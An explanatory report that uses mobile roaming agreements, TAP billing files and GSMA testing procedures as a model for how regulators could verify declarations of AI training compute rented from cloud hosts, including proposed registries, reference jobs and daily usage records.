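# Mobile roaming agreements and billing records as a model for verifying AI compute declarations

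## How mobile roaming works and what a compute declaration is

Roaming means using a mobile phone on a network its owner doesn't subscribe to, usually in another country. The subscriber pays one company, the home network, while another, the visited network, carries the calls and data. The visited network measures what the phone uses, reports it to the home network and charges the home network for it. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, writes the common rules, including the file formats for these reports and the procedure for rejecting a faulty one. Roughly 800 operators connect to one another this way, according to *A first look at the IP eXchange Ecosystem* (Lutu, Perino and colleagues, 2020).

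AI companies often buy computing on similar terms. A developer (the company that trains or owns a model) rents chips in a data centre belonging to a host such as Microsoft or Amazon, and the host meters the rental and sends a bill. Regulators care how much computing is used because new abilities and new risks are likely to appear first in models that took a great deal of it, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Regulators mostly have to rely on what the companies tell them. A compute declaration is a statement from a developer or host to an outside body of how much computing someone used, who used it and what it was for. The verifier is the outside body that checks the declaration, whether a regulator, an auditor or a treaty organisation.

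Roaming looks like a useful model for compute declarations because companies that do not trust each other have settled roaming bills for decades. Roaming has two parties, and if the visited network overstates the use, the home network overpays and usually has its own measurements to dispute the bill. The comparison is limited because a compute declaration adds a third party, the verifier, who loses no money if a figure is wrong and has no measurements to check it against.

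### A roaming session from arrival to payment

Suppose a subscriber of a Spanish network lands in Canada and switches on a phone. The phone picks a Canadian network from a ranked list supplied by the home network and identifies itself with the subscriber number on its SIM card. *DICE* (Lutu, Bagnulo and Perino, 2020) describes the next steps. The Canadian network recognises the number as belonging to a Spanish operator and checks whether it has a roaming agreement with that operator. Without one, it refuses service. Otherwise, it sends the Spanish network a request to confirm that the subscriber is genuine, so the Canadian operator doesn't have to establish the traveller's identity itself. The request travels over a signalling network that a third company usually runs.

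Data then starts to flow, usually through home routing. The Canadian network sends the traffic through a tunnel to Spain, where the Spanish network connects it to the internet. Each network logs the traffic at its own end of the tunnel, so there are two records of the same use. Home routing slows the connection, but Lutu and colleagues attribute its popularity to a lack of trust between operators and to the home network's unwillingness to show a foreign company charging information about its customers. The alternative, local breakout, sends the traffic straight to the internet in Canada. It is faster, but the home network has to trust the visited network's count of the data used.

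To bill for roaming, the visited network later converts its logs into a TAP file, the industry's standard usage record, and sends it to the home network through a clearing house, an intermediary that handles records for many operators. *Bandcoin* (2021) describes this process briefly. *DICE* gives a fuller account, in which both operators produce TAP files and the clearing house compares them. The clearing house resolves small differences automatically, but people handle most disputes case by case. GSMA's *IDS B2B Interfaces*, an outline of the billing standards, describes TAP files going only from the visited network to the home network. In either account, the home network can compare the charge with its own log. Since 2001 it has also had a standard way to return faulty records, the RAP file. To limit fraud, a separate channel carries call information to the home network within four hours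 of a call's end.

Once the records agree, the home network pays monthly, yearly or whenever the debt passes a set amount, depending on the partners. It also bills the traveller on its own tariff. It used to need the TAP file for this, but with home routing it can use its own log. GSMA's *Revamping roaming for the future* (2026) therefore concludes that home-routed operators no longer need to exchange TAP records and can send each other aggregated usage reports instead, with detailed records where there is a business need. A verifier of compute declarations lacks the second measurement of usage that is making detailed records optional for these operators.

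Lutu and colleagues write that operators have reported major revenue losses in roaming, mainly from incomplete records, late records, unpaid debts and fraud. They were proposing a blockchain system to replace the clearing houses, so they had some reason to emphasize the faults. An operator can tolerate errors in some records because the typical item is small. In their data from one European operator in April 2019, the median visiting smartphone that used any data moved about one megabyte a day, and the median visit lasted about two and a half days.

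### A training run on rented chips

In this report, a chip means an AI accelerator, a processor designed to do very many simple calculations at once. Training is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Serving, usually called inference in the research literature, means running the finished model to answer its users. Both consist of arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding pairs of numbers, and each such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP count is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A compute threshold is a total above which some rule applies. The best known is 10^26 operations, above which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report a training run.

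Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days, assuming the chips achieve 34% of their top speed. That is about 130 million chip-hours, the unit hosts usually bill in, where one chip-hour is one chip used for one hour. The estimate is probably too high, because it implies a top speed of some 630 trillion operations per second for each chip. Nvidia quotes about 990 trillion for the faster version of the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and at that speed about 38,000 chips would be enough. One assumption can therefore change the number of chips behind a single threshold by a third or more, even when nobody misreports anything.

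For the training run, the developer signs a contract for a cluster, which is a group of linked machines. The host assigns the machines and starts timing their use, and the developer loads its own code and data. For three months, the chips work on pieces of the same problem and constantly exchange results. At the end, the developer has a trained model, and the host has meter readings and an invoice.

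The host knows which chips it supplied and for how many hours, how much power the cluster drew, and how much traffic passed between the machines. Some hosts also record how busy each chip was. Heim and colleagues compiled this list from privacy policies, public data and conversations with hosts, including six interviews with large and small commercial providers. They judge the billing data very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. But hosts by design do not look at a customer's code or data, so they can only infer what the job was. Classifiers that use the machines' readings have reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs of ten different designs, but Heim and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to commercial data centres. Researchers mostly generated the test jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting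 an innocent customer to a regulator. A host's records also don't cover what the same developer is running at another host.

The developer knows the size of the model and how much data went through it, and can calculate the number of operations from these. It also knows which runs failed and had to start again, and which other hosts it used. It has no access to the host's instruments beyond what the host chooses to share.

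The verifier sees the declaration and any records that the other two parties hand over. This is roughly the position of a home network under local breakout, which has to trust the visited network's count. Operators have mostly chosen slower connections to avoid that position, but researchers still want to make local breakout work. *Trustworthy Local Breakout* proposes recording the subscriber's usage in verifiable credentials, a form of digitally signed statement. This adds a new kind of evidence where the home network has no count of its own, rather than just asking for a better usage record.

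Unlike a roaming bill, a compute declaration often depends on what the usage was for, since 130 million chip-hours could be one training run above the threshold, a dozen runs below it, or months of serving. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total use still sets an upper limit on any single run. A developer whose whole bill falls short of the threshold therefore cannot have crossed it at that host, but a larger bill does not show whether any single run crossed it.

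### Which part matches which

| In roaming | In AI computing | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Home network | Developer | Well: each pays for service from another company's equipment |
| Visited network | Host | Well: each owns the equipment and a meter |
| Subscriber's phone | Training or serving job | Loosely: the subscriber is an outside customer, while a training job is the developer's own |
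| Roaming agreement | Cloud contract | Well in purpose, though each host sets its own terms |
| Home network's confirmation of the subscriber | Host's identity check on the developer | Loosely: no other company vouches for the developer |
| TAP file | Billing record of chips and hours | Loosely: major hosts do not publish how they meter and invoice |
| Home network's traffic log | Developer's training logs | Well, but the developer keeps them private |
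| RAP file | Complaint about a bill | Loosely: the two companies sort it out between themselves |
| Clearing house | No established equivalent | |
| No equivalent | Compute declaration | |
| No equivalent | Verifier | |

The top of the table applies only when the host and the developer are separate companies. Some developers own their data centres, so there may never be a bill between host and developer. No published work appears to apply roaming billing to compute declarations. The nearest use of the idea is on the website of the cloud company Nscale, where *ai roaming* means moving a live serving session from one provider's hardware to another's.

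### The plan to enlist cloud hosts

Writers on AI policy have instead taken banks as their model. Heim and colleagues give the fullest account in a 2024 paper that proposes four roles for hosts. As securers, hosts would protect models from theft. As record keepers, they would retain data on who used how much computing. As verifiers, they would check that a customer's activity matched the customer's report, and as enforcers, they could cut off a customer who broke the rules. The paper's precedents include airlines, which must check passengers' identities, and banks, which must look out for money laundering. It also mentions telephone companies, but only because some countries require them to retain data on their customers' activities.

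One procedure in the paper resembles roaming. The host asks a customer what a large job is for, compares the answer with its own readings and investigates if the two disagree. In roaming, however, the company that receives the usage record checks it against its own log, whereas here the host writes the usage record and checks the customer's statement against it. The verifier has to take the host's word for the result unless someone also checks the host. Heim and colleagues called their proposal a conceptual model and acknowledged that much remained to be done. They thought record keeping was highly feasible with existing tools, and that estimating total computing was feasible for large jobs. At the time, no one could check which data or code a customer had used without looking at it directly.

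Later papers have mostly extended the plan. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have regulators inspect the hosts' customer records and usage logs, which would provide some check on the hosts themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that two of the duties, identity checks on customers and record keeping, could in principle also apply to serving models, though a host there handles many small automated requests rather than a few long jobs. Other papers raise problems with the plan. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer whom one host turns away can spread the work over several, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially workable.

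Legislators have taken up much less of it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud hosts identify their foreign customers and report large training runs by them. The AI law database AGORA lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a March 2025 copy of the rule. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law but put duties only on developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, also covered hosts, but it failed. A bill introduced by two members of Congress in June 2026 would allow but not require hosts to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). In December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still asking the government to make hosts vet customers who build AI on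 their platforms and flag suspicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft head urges Congress to mandate US AI safety testing laws*, which covers a speech and interview he gave.

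## Agreements, identifiers and tests before service begins

Two mobile operators sign a roaming agreement, exchange technical data and test the billing before the first traveller can connect. They repeat some of the tests for as long as the service runs. Much of this routine could carry over to cloud computing. It catches mistakes well but offers little protection against deliberate deception.

### The agreement and its annexes

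A roaming agreement covers the services that the visited network will provide, their price, and how the two companies will exchange records and money. A GSMA working group on wholesale agreements maintains the templates, according to GSMA's *Networks, roaming and interconnect*. The standard agreement consists of three documents, numbered AA.12, AA.13 and AA.14. AA.12 contains the general terms, such as those on liability and confidentiality; AA.13 contains the common annexes, which bind both companies in the same way; and AA.14 contains the individual annexes, which each company fills in for itself. Wind Hellas' *Direct Wholesale Roaming Access Agreement* (2013), the contract that the Greek operator offered to other networks, includes all three among its entry requirements.

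AT&T Wireless' *Roaming Agreement for GSM/GPRS* (2003), a contract with another American operator, has one set of common annexes and a set of individual annexes for each company, because each is the visited network for the other's customers. The rules for TAP files are in a common annex, since both companies have to handle the files the same way. The tariff is in an individual annex, and a company can normally change its own tariff on 60 days' written notice. According to GSMA's *Overview of International Mobile Roaming* (2012), the home network owes the volumes in the TAP files multiplied by the agreed rates.

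The two American companies also agreed in advance to count 720 kilobytes of voice data as one minute, falling to 300 once they had installed a more efficient way of encoding speech. They needed this conversion because their rates were per minute, but they expected voice calls to one day travel as data, which the network would measure in kilobytes. A compute contract that bills in chip-hours needs a similar conversion when the law measures compute in operations.

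Technical details change too often to be written into the contract, so operators keep them in a data sheet called IR.21. GSMA's *GSM Association Roaming Database, Structure and Updating* (2025) describes its contents, which include number ranges, equipment addresses with their time zones, supported services, test numbers and contacts for troubleshooting. An operator must enter a change at least three months before it takes effect, and the system then notifies the other operators automatically. An operator can restrict most of its sheet to chosen partners, but all users of the system can see the sections on its identity, networks and contact details. GSMA's *IR.21* (2026) reports that up to 800 operators use the electronic version, with as many as eight updates a day. It also describes a planned feature that lets recipients mark an update as implemented or rejected and send back a comment,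 so the sender can see which partners have acted on it.

### Codes that nobody can reuse

Every roaming record has to identify the companies it concerns, and operators use TADIG codes to do this. Each code has five characters, three for the country and two for the company, so a Swedish network might be SWE01. The last two characters can be letters or digits, which gives 36 × 36 = 1,296 codes per country. GSMA's *TADIG Code Naming Conventions* (2013) sets aside 52 of them for private use.

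A company must register its TADIG code with GSMA before using it in any exchange of data. The company cannot change its code, and GSMA never reissues a deleted one, so an old billing file still identifies the company that wrote it, even if that company has since closed. A company also needs a separate code for each point at which it exchanges a given kind of file, and often for each line of business. For example, a clearing house that opens a second exchange point in another city must apply for another code. Some operators, including Wind Hellas and the Portuguese operator DIGI, do business only with applicants whose network number corresponds to a single TADIG code.

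The codes are a less reliable guide to where a network is. In 2013 operators in Serbia and Montenegro still had codes beginning with YUG, for Yugoslavia, and GSMA listed several French codes for networks outside the area that the prefix implies. A company can also have several codes (AT&T has seven in an example in the IR.21 document), so the data sheet opens with a summary of all of them.

### Why hubs arose

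Under the original model, every pair of networks needs its own agreement, so complete coverage of n networks takes n(n − 1)/2 agreements. That is 179,700 agreements for 600 networks and 319,600 for 800. Operators sign far fewer in practice. GSMA's *TAP Testing Toolkit* (2016), a brochure for billing-test software, reports that many companies have more than 200 agreements each.

The later agreements are often not worth the trouble. An operator that already has partners in a region gains little from adding another, according to GSMA's *Technical Architecture Alternatives for Open Connectivity Roaming Hubbing Model* (2021), and new networks struggle to interest established ones. A roaming hub solves this by connecting to many networks and signing one contract with each, so 600 networks could in principle need only 600 contracts. Orange's *Open Roaming Hub*, for example, offers many partners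 through a single contract, and Orange staff perform all the tests. Lutu and colleagues describe hubs and direct agreements existing side by side.

A hub also puts a third company between the network that measures the use and the network that pays for it. GSMA therefore requires hubs to show each network who is at the other end, and forbids them to alter information about the traffic unless GSMA specifications, the law or an agreement between the parties calls for it. No more than two hubs may stand between a pair of networks. Hubs still complicate identification, because a hub that handles billing files needs alias codes for the networks it represents. In an example from the TADIG rules, one Swedish network has three codes, its own and one from each of two hubs.

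Contracts multiply more slowly for compute than for roaming, because developers buy from hosts and rarely sell to them. Ten hosts and 20 developers could sign at most 200 contracts, whereas 30 mobile networks could sign 435. The case for a shared intermediary is stronger on the verifiers' side. If 30 countries each tested 50 hosts separately, they would have to arrange 1,500 sets of tests, while a common testing body would need 50.

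### Testing the connection

GSMA's *Organisation of GSM International Roaming Tests* (2025), known as IR.23, saves work by dividing testing into three stages. An operator checks equipment only once for each type and manufacturer, so those checks can be long and thorough. Checks on a partnership have to fit into a few hours because the operator repeats them with every partner.

Stage 1 is self-certification, in which the operator itself certifies that its equipment handles the signalling protocols, the rules by which networks exchange messages about a subscriber. For the oldest of these protocols, it can test against an international standard, rely on the acceptance tests it ran when it took delivery of the equipment, or test every combination of versions in its own network. It repeats the work when it introduces a new kind of equipment, adds a new manufacturer or installs a major software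 upgrade.

In stage 2 the partners exchange numbers and addresses, mostly through IR.21. They also name contacts for faults and planned maintenance, and forecast how many signalling messages they will send, so the carriers between them can provide enough capacity.

Stage 3 tests the service end to end, separately for each partnership. Testers check that a visiting phone can register, make and receive calls, send texts and use data, and that features such as call barring work abroad. The partners can also exchange billing data during these tests.

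Testing continues after launch. Operators may need to repeat tests after a major upgrade on either side, a change to a country's numbering plan, or a change of manufacturer for an existing piece of equipment. The visited operator decides whether to repeat them and which ones to include. Every week, the visited operator or a hub must also set up calls with test SIM cards from each home network, through every type of switching equipment that visitors use. If the home network has two types of subscriber database, the calls are made twice. They confirm that roaming still works, because a fault affecting only one partner's customers could otherwise go unnoticed until they complained.

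### Testing the bill

A call can go through and still be charged wrongly, so operators run separate billing tests, known as TADIG tests after the group that set the formats. In the procedure the GSMA brochure describes, testers on the visited network make a series of calls with the home network's test SIMs and log each one. The visited network's billing system turns the calls into a TAP file. The visited operator checks the file against the standard and matches every charge to a test in the log. For example, a three-minute call logged at 2:05 should appear in the file with the same SIM, time and duration, charged at the agreed rate. The visited operator sends the results to the home network, which runs the same checks on the file and can then certify the results.

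GSMA recommends the procedure for every new or updated agreement, service or billing system. One reason is that the standards are so complex that two companies can read them differently, and one then produces files that the other rejects. The software lets partners agree to switch off some checks. It also has a cloning function for operators that have upgraded their billing systems and need to retest with every partner. They can copy one partner's test file, replace the subscriber numbers and send it to the next partner. This saves a lot of time, but the next partner then certifies records of calls that its own SIMs never made.

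Contracts make these tests a condition of service. Under O2 Slovakia's *Direct Wholesale Roaming Access Agreement/Wholesale Roaming Resale Agreement*, which follows a related GSMA template, commercial roaming starts on a date that both companies agree in writing after completing the network and billing tests. O2 Slovakia, as the visited network, sends certificates confirming that the tests succeeded. The home network supplies the test cards with their numbers and PINs, and nobody pays for test traffic before launch. After launch, test-card traffic above an agreed free allowance counts as ordinary use.

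The visited network therefore holds the test cards, makes the calls, writes the records and decides when to retest. This works because both networks want an accurate bill, or at least want to avoid a dispute, and because the home network often has its own log of real traffic. If a verifier copied the procedure unchanged, the host would be testing itself.

### A registry for computing

A verifier first needs permanent codes for hosts, their sites and their customers. The TADIG rules transfer almost directly. Hosts would register each code before using it in a declaration, nobody would ever reissue a code, and each metering point would have its own. The registry would also have to link every alias and subsidiary to a parent company. Otherwise a developer could rent chips through three affiliates and appear as three medium-sized customers. The Yugoslav codes are a reason to record a site's location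 separately and keep it up to date, instead of building it into a permanent identifier.

Each site would then have a data sheet like IR.21. It would list the types and numbers of chips, their top speeds, the links between them, the version of the metering software and a contact for queries. Hosts would announce major changes in advance and log small ones, such as replacing broken chips, as they happened. As in roaming, some sections of the sheet could be public and others open only to the verifier, because hosts may consider the exact size of a cluster a trade secret.

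Resold capacity needs its own entry. Mobile operators sometimes lease network addresses to other companies, which makes it harder to tell who is sending a message. Under the IR.21 rules, operators should mark the leased addresses and name the company using each one. A host that sells part of a cluster through a reseller could declare that part in the same way.

The compute registry would be harder to keep complete than IR.21. If an operator leaves a range of numbers out of its IR.21 data sheet, its partners may fail to recognise them and calls may not connect, so the operator has a reason to correct the omission. A data centre missing from the registry could still serve its customers normally, so its host would lose nothing by leaving it out. The verifier would need some other way to learn that the data centre existed.

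### Checking the customer

Banks use know-your-customer checks to establish who an account holder is and who is behind them, and roaming has a similar check for companies. In its *Wholesale Roaming Resale Access Reference Offer*, published under EU access rules, the Maltese operator Epic asks an applicant for its registration certificate, proof that it may sell roaming in the EU, its assigned number ranges, its last annual report and a description of its fraud controls. Epic aims to review the request within two weeks and gives the applicant ten working days to correct any problems.

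Applicants also have to forecast their use. The German operator Telekom asks for an estimate covering the first 12 months, and Wind Hellas asks for a new one every six months. If actual traffic differs from the forecast by 10% or more, Wind Hellas no longer has to meet its service guarantees. It also requires a bank guarantee of at least €10,000, which it adjusts to about three months of actual charges. Operators use these terms to plan capacity and avoid bad debts, but a forecast would also be useful to a verifier. If a developer had to state before a run how many chips it would use, for how long and for what, the verifier could later compare that statement with the records.

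In addition to the checks on the company, the visited network confirms each subscriber with the home network, and it has a financial reason to do this properly. Under both the AT&T Wireless and O2 Slovakia agreements, the home network owes nothing for use by a subscriber whom the visited network failed to authenticate, unless the home network collects the money from that subscriber. A cloud host has no such incentive, because it gets paid by whoever holds the account, including a shell company with good credit. A regulator could create this incentive by attributing any chip-hours without a verified customer to the host.

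Roaming contracts also deal with customers who use the service for a purpose the contract doesn't cover. O2 Slovakia sells access for temporary travel and wants to prevent permanent use of a foreign SIM. It can't tell why a person is in Slovakia, so it counts 91 days of use by the same SIM within four months as permanent roaming. A compute contract could similarly presume that a large group of linked chips running for one customer for several weeks is being used for training, unless the customer shows otherwise. The rule would be crude, and developers could stay just below the limit, but the host could apply it without looking at anyone's code.

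### Audit rights in the contract

Roaming agreements treat their own contents and almost everything the companies tell each other as confidential, with an exception for the authorities. The O2 Slovakia contract allows either company to pass information to a regulator or court that requires it. Confidentiality therefore does not block a regulator that already has the power to demand records, but the exception does not give that power to a regulator that lacks it or to a private auditor.

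Companies have agreed to share figures with each other when a price depended on them. AT&T Wireless's partner paid a different rate once its customers' calls on AT&T's network exceeded a set share of all their calls on any network. AT&T could count the minutes on its own network but not the total, so the agreement required each side to give the other enough information to work out the excess. For part of the term, AT&T also had to produce quarterly reports on request, showing how it calculated the average revenues on which later prices could depend. A host is in a similar position when a developer also rents chips elsewhere, because it can measure use of its own chips but not the developer's total. A duty to disclose, like the one in this agreement, is cheaper than an inspection but relies on the other side's figures.

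A compute contract designed for verification would also require the host to keep its raw meter readings for a fixed period and let the verifier inspect the metering system. The developer would consent in advance to the release of its usage records, so that the host could not refuse on grounds of customer confidentiality. The contract would have to permit test jobs, because a verifier that runs unexplained work on a host's machines may otherwise be breaking the terms of service.

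Outsiders can read such clauses in some securities filings. The AT&T agreement was an exhibit to a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with asterisks replacing the prices. Readers can still see which annex governs billing records, how much notice a tariff change requires and what information the companies must give each other. If a cloud contract were disclosed with its prices redacted, a verifier could see how the host meters use and who may audit the meter.

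### Reference jobs

The compute counterpart of a test call is a reference job, whose size the verifier knows before the host runs it. The simplest kind is repeated matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the time in training. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² numbers in the result requires n multiplications and about as many additions. With n = 16,384, one matrix multiplication takes about 8.8 trillion operations, and repeating it 11.4 million times takes about 10^20.

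If the verifier runs this job on 64 chips that each achieve 600 trillion operations per second, it should take about 43 minutes, or 46 chip-hours. The verifier times the job with its own clock and saves some of the results to confirm that the chips did the work. If the contract specifies billing by the minute, the bill should show about 46 chip-hours. A bill for 64 chip-hours would mean that the host had rounded up to the full hour. If the host also records how busy the chips were, the verifier can compare that reading with the known number of operations.

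The roaming stages suggest a schedule for testing compute meters. A host would certify each chip model and version of metering software once, through lengthy tests, as in stage 1. It would then run a shorter reference job at each site before the first customer arrived, after any major change, and at regular intervals. At least one early test should use the whole cluster, because a job of 10^20 operations is a million times smaller than a run at the 10^26 threshold. The smaller job will not show whether the meter works across thousands of chips, through failures and restarts, or when a job runs past the end of a billing month.

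A correctly reported reference job shows that the meter worked for that job. The test would expose a late start, missing chips, a confusion of time zones or a misreading of the contract. How much it shows about whether the host reports other jobs honestly depends heavily on whether the host can recognise the test.

| Problem | Reference job that the host knows about | Reference job that looks like ordinary work |
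|---|---|---|
| Meter counts wrongly for everyone | Found | Found |
| Host alters some customers' records at random | Missed | Found eventually |
| Host alters the records of one chosen customer | Missed | Missed, unless the job runs in that customer's account |
| Customer gives a false purpose for its work | Missed | Missed |
| Host runs a site that it never registered | Missed | Missed |

Roaming's test SIMs fall in the middle column, since the visited network knows their numbers. A verifier would do better to open accounts through ordinary-looking customers and use them to train small models, since few paying customers would multiply the same matrices for an hour. If a host falsifies one record in ten at random, the chance that k hidden tests all miss the fraud is 0.9^k, so 29 tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. But a host with something to hide would probably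 alter only the records of the one developer whose run was close to a threshold, and hidden tests in other accounts would then find nothing false, however many the verifier ran.

To test that developer's records, the verifier would have to run its job inside the developer's account, among the real work. The developer would have to agree to this and could warn the host. Even without a warning, the host could report the test correctly and leave out a different block of chips. To catch this, the verifier would have to account for every chip at the site over the whole period, including those the host listed as idle.

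## What a usage record contains

After testing, the visited network sends TAP files for real traffic, and the home network decides from their contents whether to pay. Most fields in a TAP file help the recipient catch a particular kind of mistake. A daily record for rented AI chips could use nearly all of these fields, but it would also need new ones, such as what the customer was using the chips for.

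### The parts of a TAP file

GSMA introduced TAP in 1991, when roaming meant voice calls, and later extended it to texts, prepaid services and data, according to the telecoms blog Nick vs Networking. On newer networks calls and texts also travel as data, so the files only need to list data sessions. The visited network usually leaves its files on an agreed server. The home network's software collects them, and the totals can trigger an automatic bank transfer. People don't normally read the records, so the format has to be strict enough for software to find errors.

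The blog examines a sample file covering six data sessions. The header gives the TADIG codes of the sender and the recipient, which show whether a file has gone to the wrong company. It also gives a sequence number, which rises by one with each file the sender issues to that recipient. If file 3 arrives directly after file 1, file 2 is missing. Oracle's billing software, whose manual lists the checks a home network can run, processes file 3 anyway and reports the gap. A repeated number may mean that the visited network is charging twice for the same sessions.

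If no travellers used the network during a period, the visited network sends a notification file with the codes, a sequence number and the time, but no charges. Without this file, the home network could not tell a period without usage from a broken connection. Oracle's software can also send a notice to any partner that has delivered no files for seven days. A notification file is only the visited network's claim that nobody used the service, but a home network with its own traffic log can check it.

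The file also gives the times of its earliest and latest sessions. A visited network can charge for a session only if it puts the session into a TAP file within 30 days. The sample breaks this rule. Its sessions run from 24 January to 14 February 2023, but the file is dated 22 March, when even the latest session was 36 days old. If the bill were real, the home network could refuse to pay for any of the sessions.

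Amounts of money appear as whole numbers, and a separate field gives the number of decimal places. The sample's total charge is 17,920 with five decimal places, which is US$0.1792. If the two companies' systems differed by one decimal place, the bill would be ten times too high or too low. According to Oracle's manual, using a currency the partners did not agree on is a fatal error, which is grounds for rejecting the whole file.

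The totals at the end give the number of sessions and the sum of the charges. If a software fault drops one of the six sessions, or an intermediary changes a charge, the entries no longer match the totals. The mismatch disappears if someone changes the totals as well. The visited network writes both the entries and the totals, so it can produce a false file in which they match. The formal definition of TAP 3.11, which the GitHub user yodiz (2013) posted as *asn1 tap 3 11*, has no field for a digital signature in either the header or the totals.

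### The entry for one session

Each session has its own entry. The sample entry gives the SIM's number, the phone number, the start time, a duration of 84 seconds and the location. The first digits of the SIM's number identify the home network, so it is easy to catch a visited network that bills the wrong company for a traveller. The format also has an optional field for the handset's serial number, which the sample leaves out. If the same SIM appeared in two handsets at nearly the same time, someone might have cloned it.

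The entry also identifies the session and the equipment that handled it at each end, including the home network's own gateway. The home network can therefore find the same session in its own logs. A record of rented chips would need a similar link to the developer's logs.

Two fields give the quantity. The first, called chargeable units, is the amount that the subscriber actually used, which in the sample is 134,390 bytes. The second, charged units, is the amount after rounding under the roaming agreement. Here the agreement rounds up to whole kilobytes of 1,024 bytes:

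134,390 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 131.2, which rounds up to 132

132 × 1,024 = 135,168 bytes

The rounding adds 778 bytes, or about 0.6%. It matters more for short sessions, since a 1,025-byte session would count as 2,048 bytes. Because the entry contains both the measured and rounded numbers, the home network can check the measurement against its log and the rounding against the contract. With only the rounded number, it could not tell rounding from a small overcount.

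The same entry lists 65,536 bytes received and 69,632 sent, which add up to exactly 135,168. The sample therefore gives these volumes after rounding, and a home network that compared them with its own log would find a false discrepancy. Two companies have to agree on which number each field holds, which is one reason they test billing before launch.

The charge for the session is 1,320 units, or 1.32 cents. The session used 132 kilobytes, so the rate is a hundredth of a cent per kilobyte, or about ten cents per megabyte. The home network can compare this rate with the tariff in its roaming agreement. A code for the type of traffic shows which rate should apply, since a voice call carried as data may cost more than ordinary browsing.

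The home network still has to run these checks. Oracle's standard module confirms that the required fields are present, but operators must add their own checks of charges against the roaming agreement. By default, the software also doesn't look for duplicate entries within the files. Operators can even bill their customers from the visited network's charges without recalculating them. A detailed record can therefore go unchecked even though the home network pays for the mistakes.

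### A daily record for 5,000 chips

Suppose a developer rents 5,000 chips of one type at one site. Over a full day the host should account for 5,000 × 24 = 120,000 chip-hours. A compute record for that day might have a header with the host's code, the site, the developer's customer code, the chip type, the date and a sequence number, followed by these entries:

| Job | Declared purpose | Chips | Start and end | Chip-hours reserved | Chip-hours active |
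|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, run A | 4,000 | 00:00–24:00 | 96,000 | 91,200 |
| 2 | Preparing data | 800 | 08:00–18:00 | 8,000 | 6,800 |
| None | None | The remainder | 00:00–24:00 | 16,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 5,000 | | 120,000 | 98,000 |

The numbers are invented. "Reserved" means the host held the chips for this developer and could not rent them to anyone else. "Active" means a chip was running a program, even if it ran well below its top speed. The record leaves out the number of operations because the host could not estimate it from hours alone.

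The reserved and active columns correspond roughly to charged and chargeable units in a TAP file. Reserved chip-hours are 22% above active ones in this example, whereas the charged quantity in the roaming sample is only 0.6% above the amount used. A verifier with only the bill would overestimate how long the chips had been running, and one with only the active hours would not know how much capacity the developer had available.

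The row for chips without a job makes omissions visible. If the host left out a training job on 1,000 chips, the entries would no longer add up to 120,000 chip-hours unless the host reported those chips as idle. The verifier could then ask for power readings to see whether they were idle. The same check works for the whole site. If the site's data sheet lists 20,000 chips, the records for all customers, the host's own jobs and any unsold chips should add up to 480,000 chip-hours a day.

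As in roaming, the sequence number would reveal a missing day. The host would also have to send an empty record for each day a registered developer rented nothing. Otherwise, the verifier could not tell whether a developer had stopped using the site or the host had stopped reporting.

The site and chip type would let the verifier compare the record with the data sheet. A record of 6,000 chips at a site that has only 5,000 is wrong, and so is one listing a chip type that the site has never declared. Start and end times would reveal overlapping jobs on the same chips if the host also kept a list of which chips each job used. That list would be too long for a daily summary, but the verifier could ask for it when it found a discrepancy.

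The job number has to match the one in the developer's own logs, like the session identifier in a TAP file. But a job number alone will not identify a training run, because scheduling software may assign a new number each time the run restarts. If a 90-day run restarted 40 times, it could look like 41 small jobs. The record therefore needs a run code that stays the same through every restart, and at every host if the developer moves the run. Only the developer can supply this code. A dishonest developer could assign a new one halfway through, although the verifier might notice two supposedly separate runs using the same 4,000 chips one after the other.

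The declared purpose also has to come from the developer, since the host does not look at its customers' code. Ideally, the two companies would sign separately, the host for what it measured, such as chips and hours, and the developer for the run code and the purpose. If part of the record later turned out to be false, the verifier would know which company had stated it.

A digital signature is a short piece of data that a company calculates from a file with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the file has changed. If a compute record reaches the verifier through the developer, the developer could lower the total, but the host's signature would expose the change. The signature would not stop the host from signing a false record, or from signing two versions and sending one to the developer and the other to the verifier.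 The developer and the verifier should therefore each get a copy directly from the host and compare the signatures.

Errors in a compute record are also more serious than errors in a typical TAP entry. In this example, one false entry could hide 96,000 chip-hours of use in a single day.

### What cloud bills already show

Hosts already let customers download detailed billing data. Each host used to have its own format, and a company that rented from several had to convert the data itself. FOCUS, an open standard for this data, sets common column names and rules. The FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS Specification v1.4* (2026) is the closest thing to a TAP standard for cloud computing, although its purpose is to help customers control costs.

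The table compares the proposed compute record with the features in version 1.4.

| Field in the compute record | In the FOCUS standard? |
|---|---|
| Host | Yes, separately from the company that issues the invoice |
| Site | Partly: region and availability zone, which may cover several buildings |
| Chip type | Usually, from the type of machine rented |
| Customer code | Partly: billing accounts and sub-accounts, but no permanent code shared by all hosts |
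| Job and run | Only if the customer labels its resources |
| Start and end | Partly: the period that each charge covers |
| Chip-hours reserved | Yes, including whether the customer used the reservation |
| Chip-hours active | No |
| Declared purpose | Only if the customer adds a label |
| Missing or incomplete data | Yes, through information on how complete and recent the data is |
| Totals | Yes, in money, with links to the invoice |
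| Signature | No |

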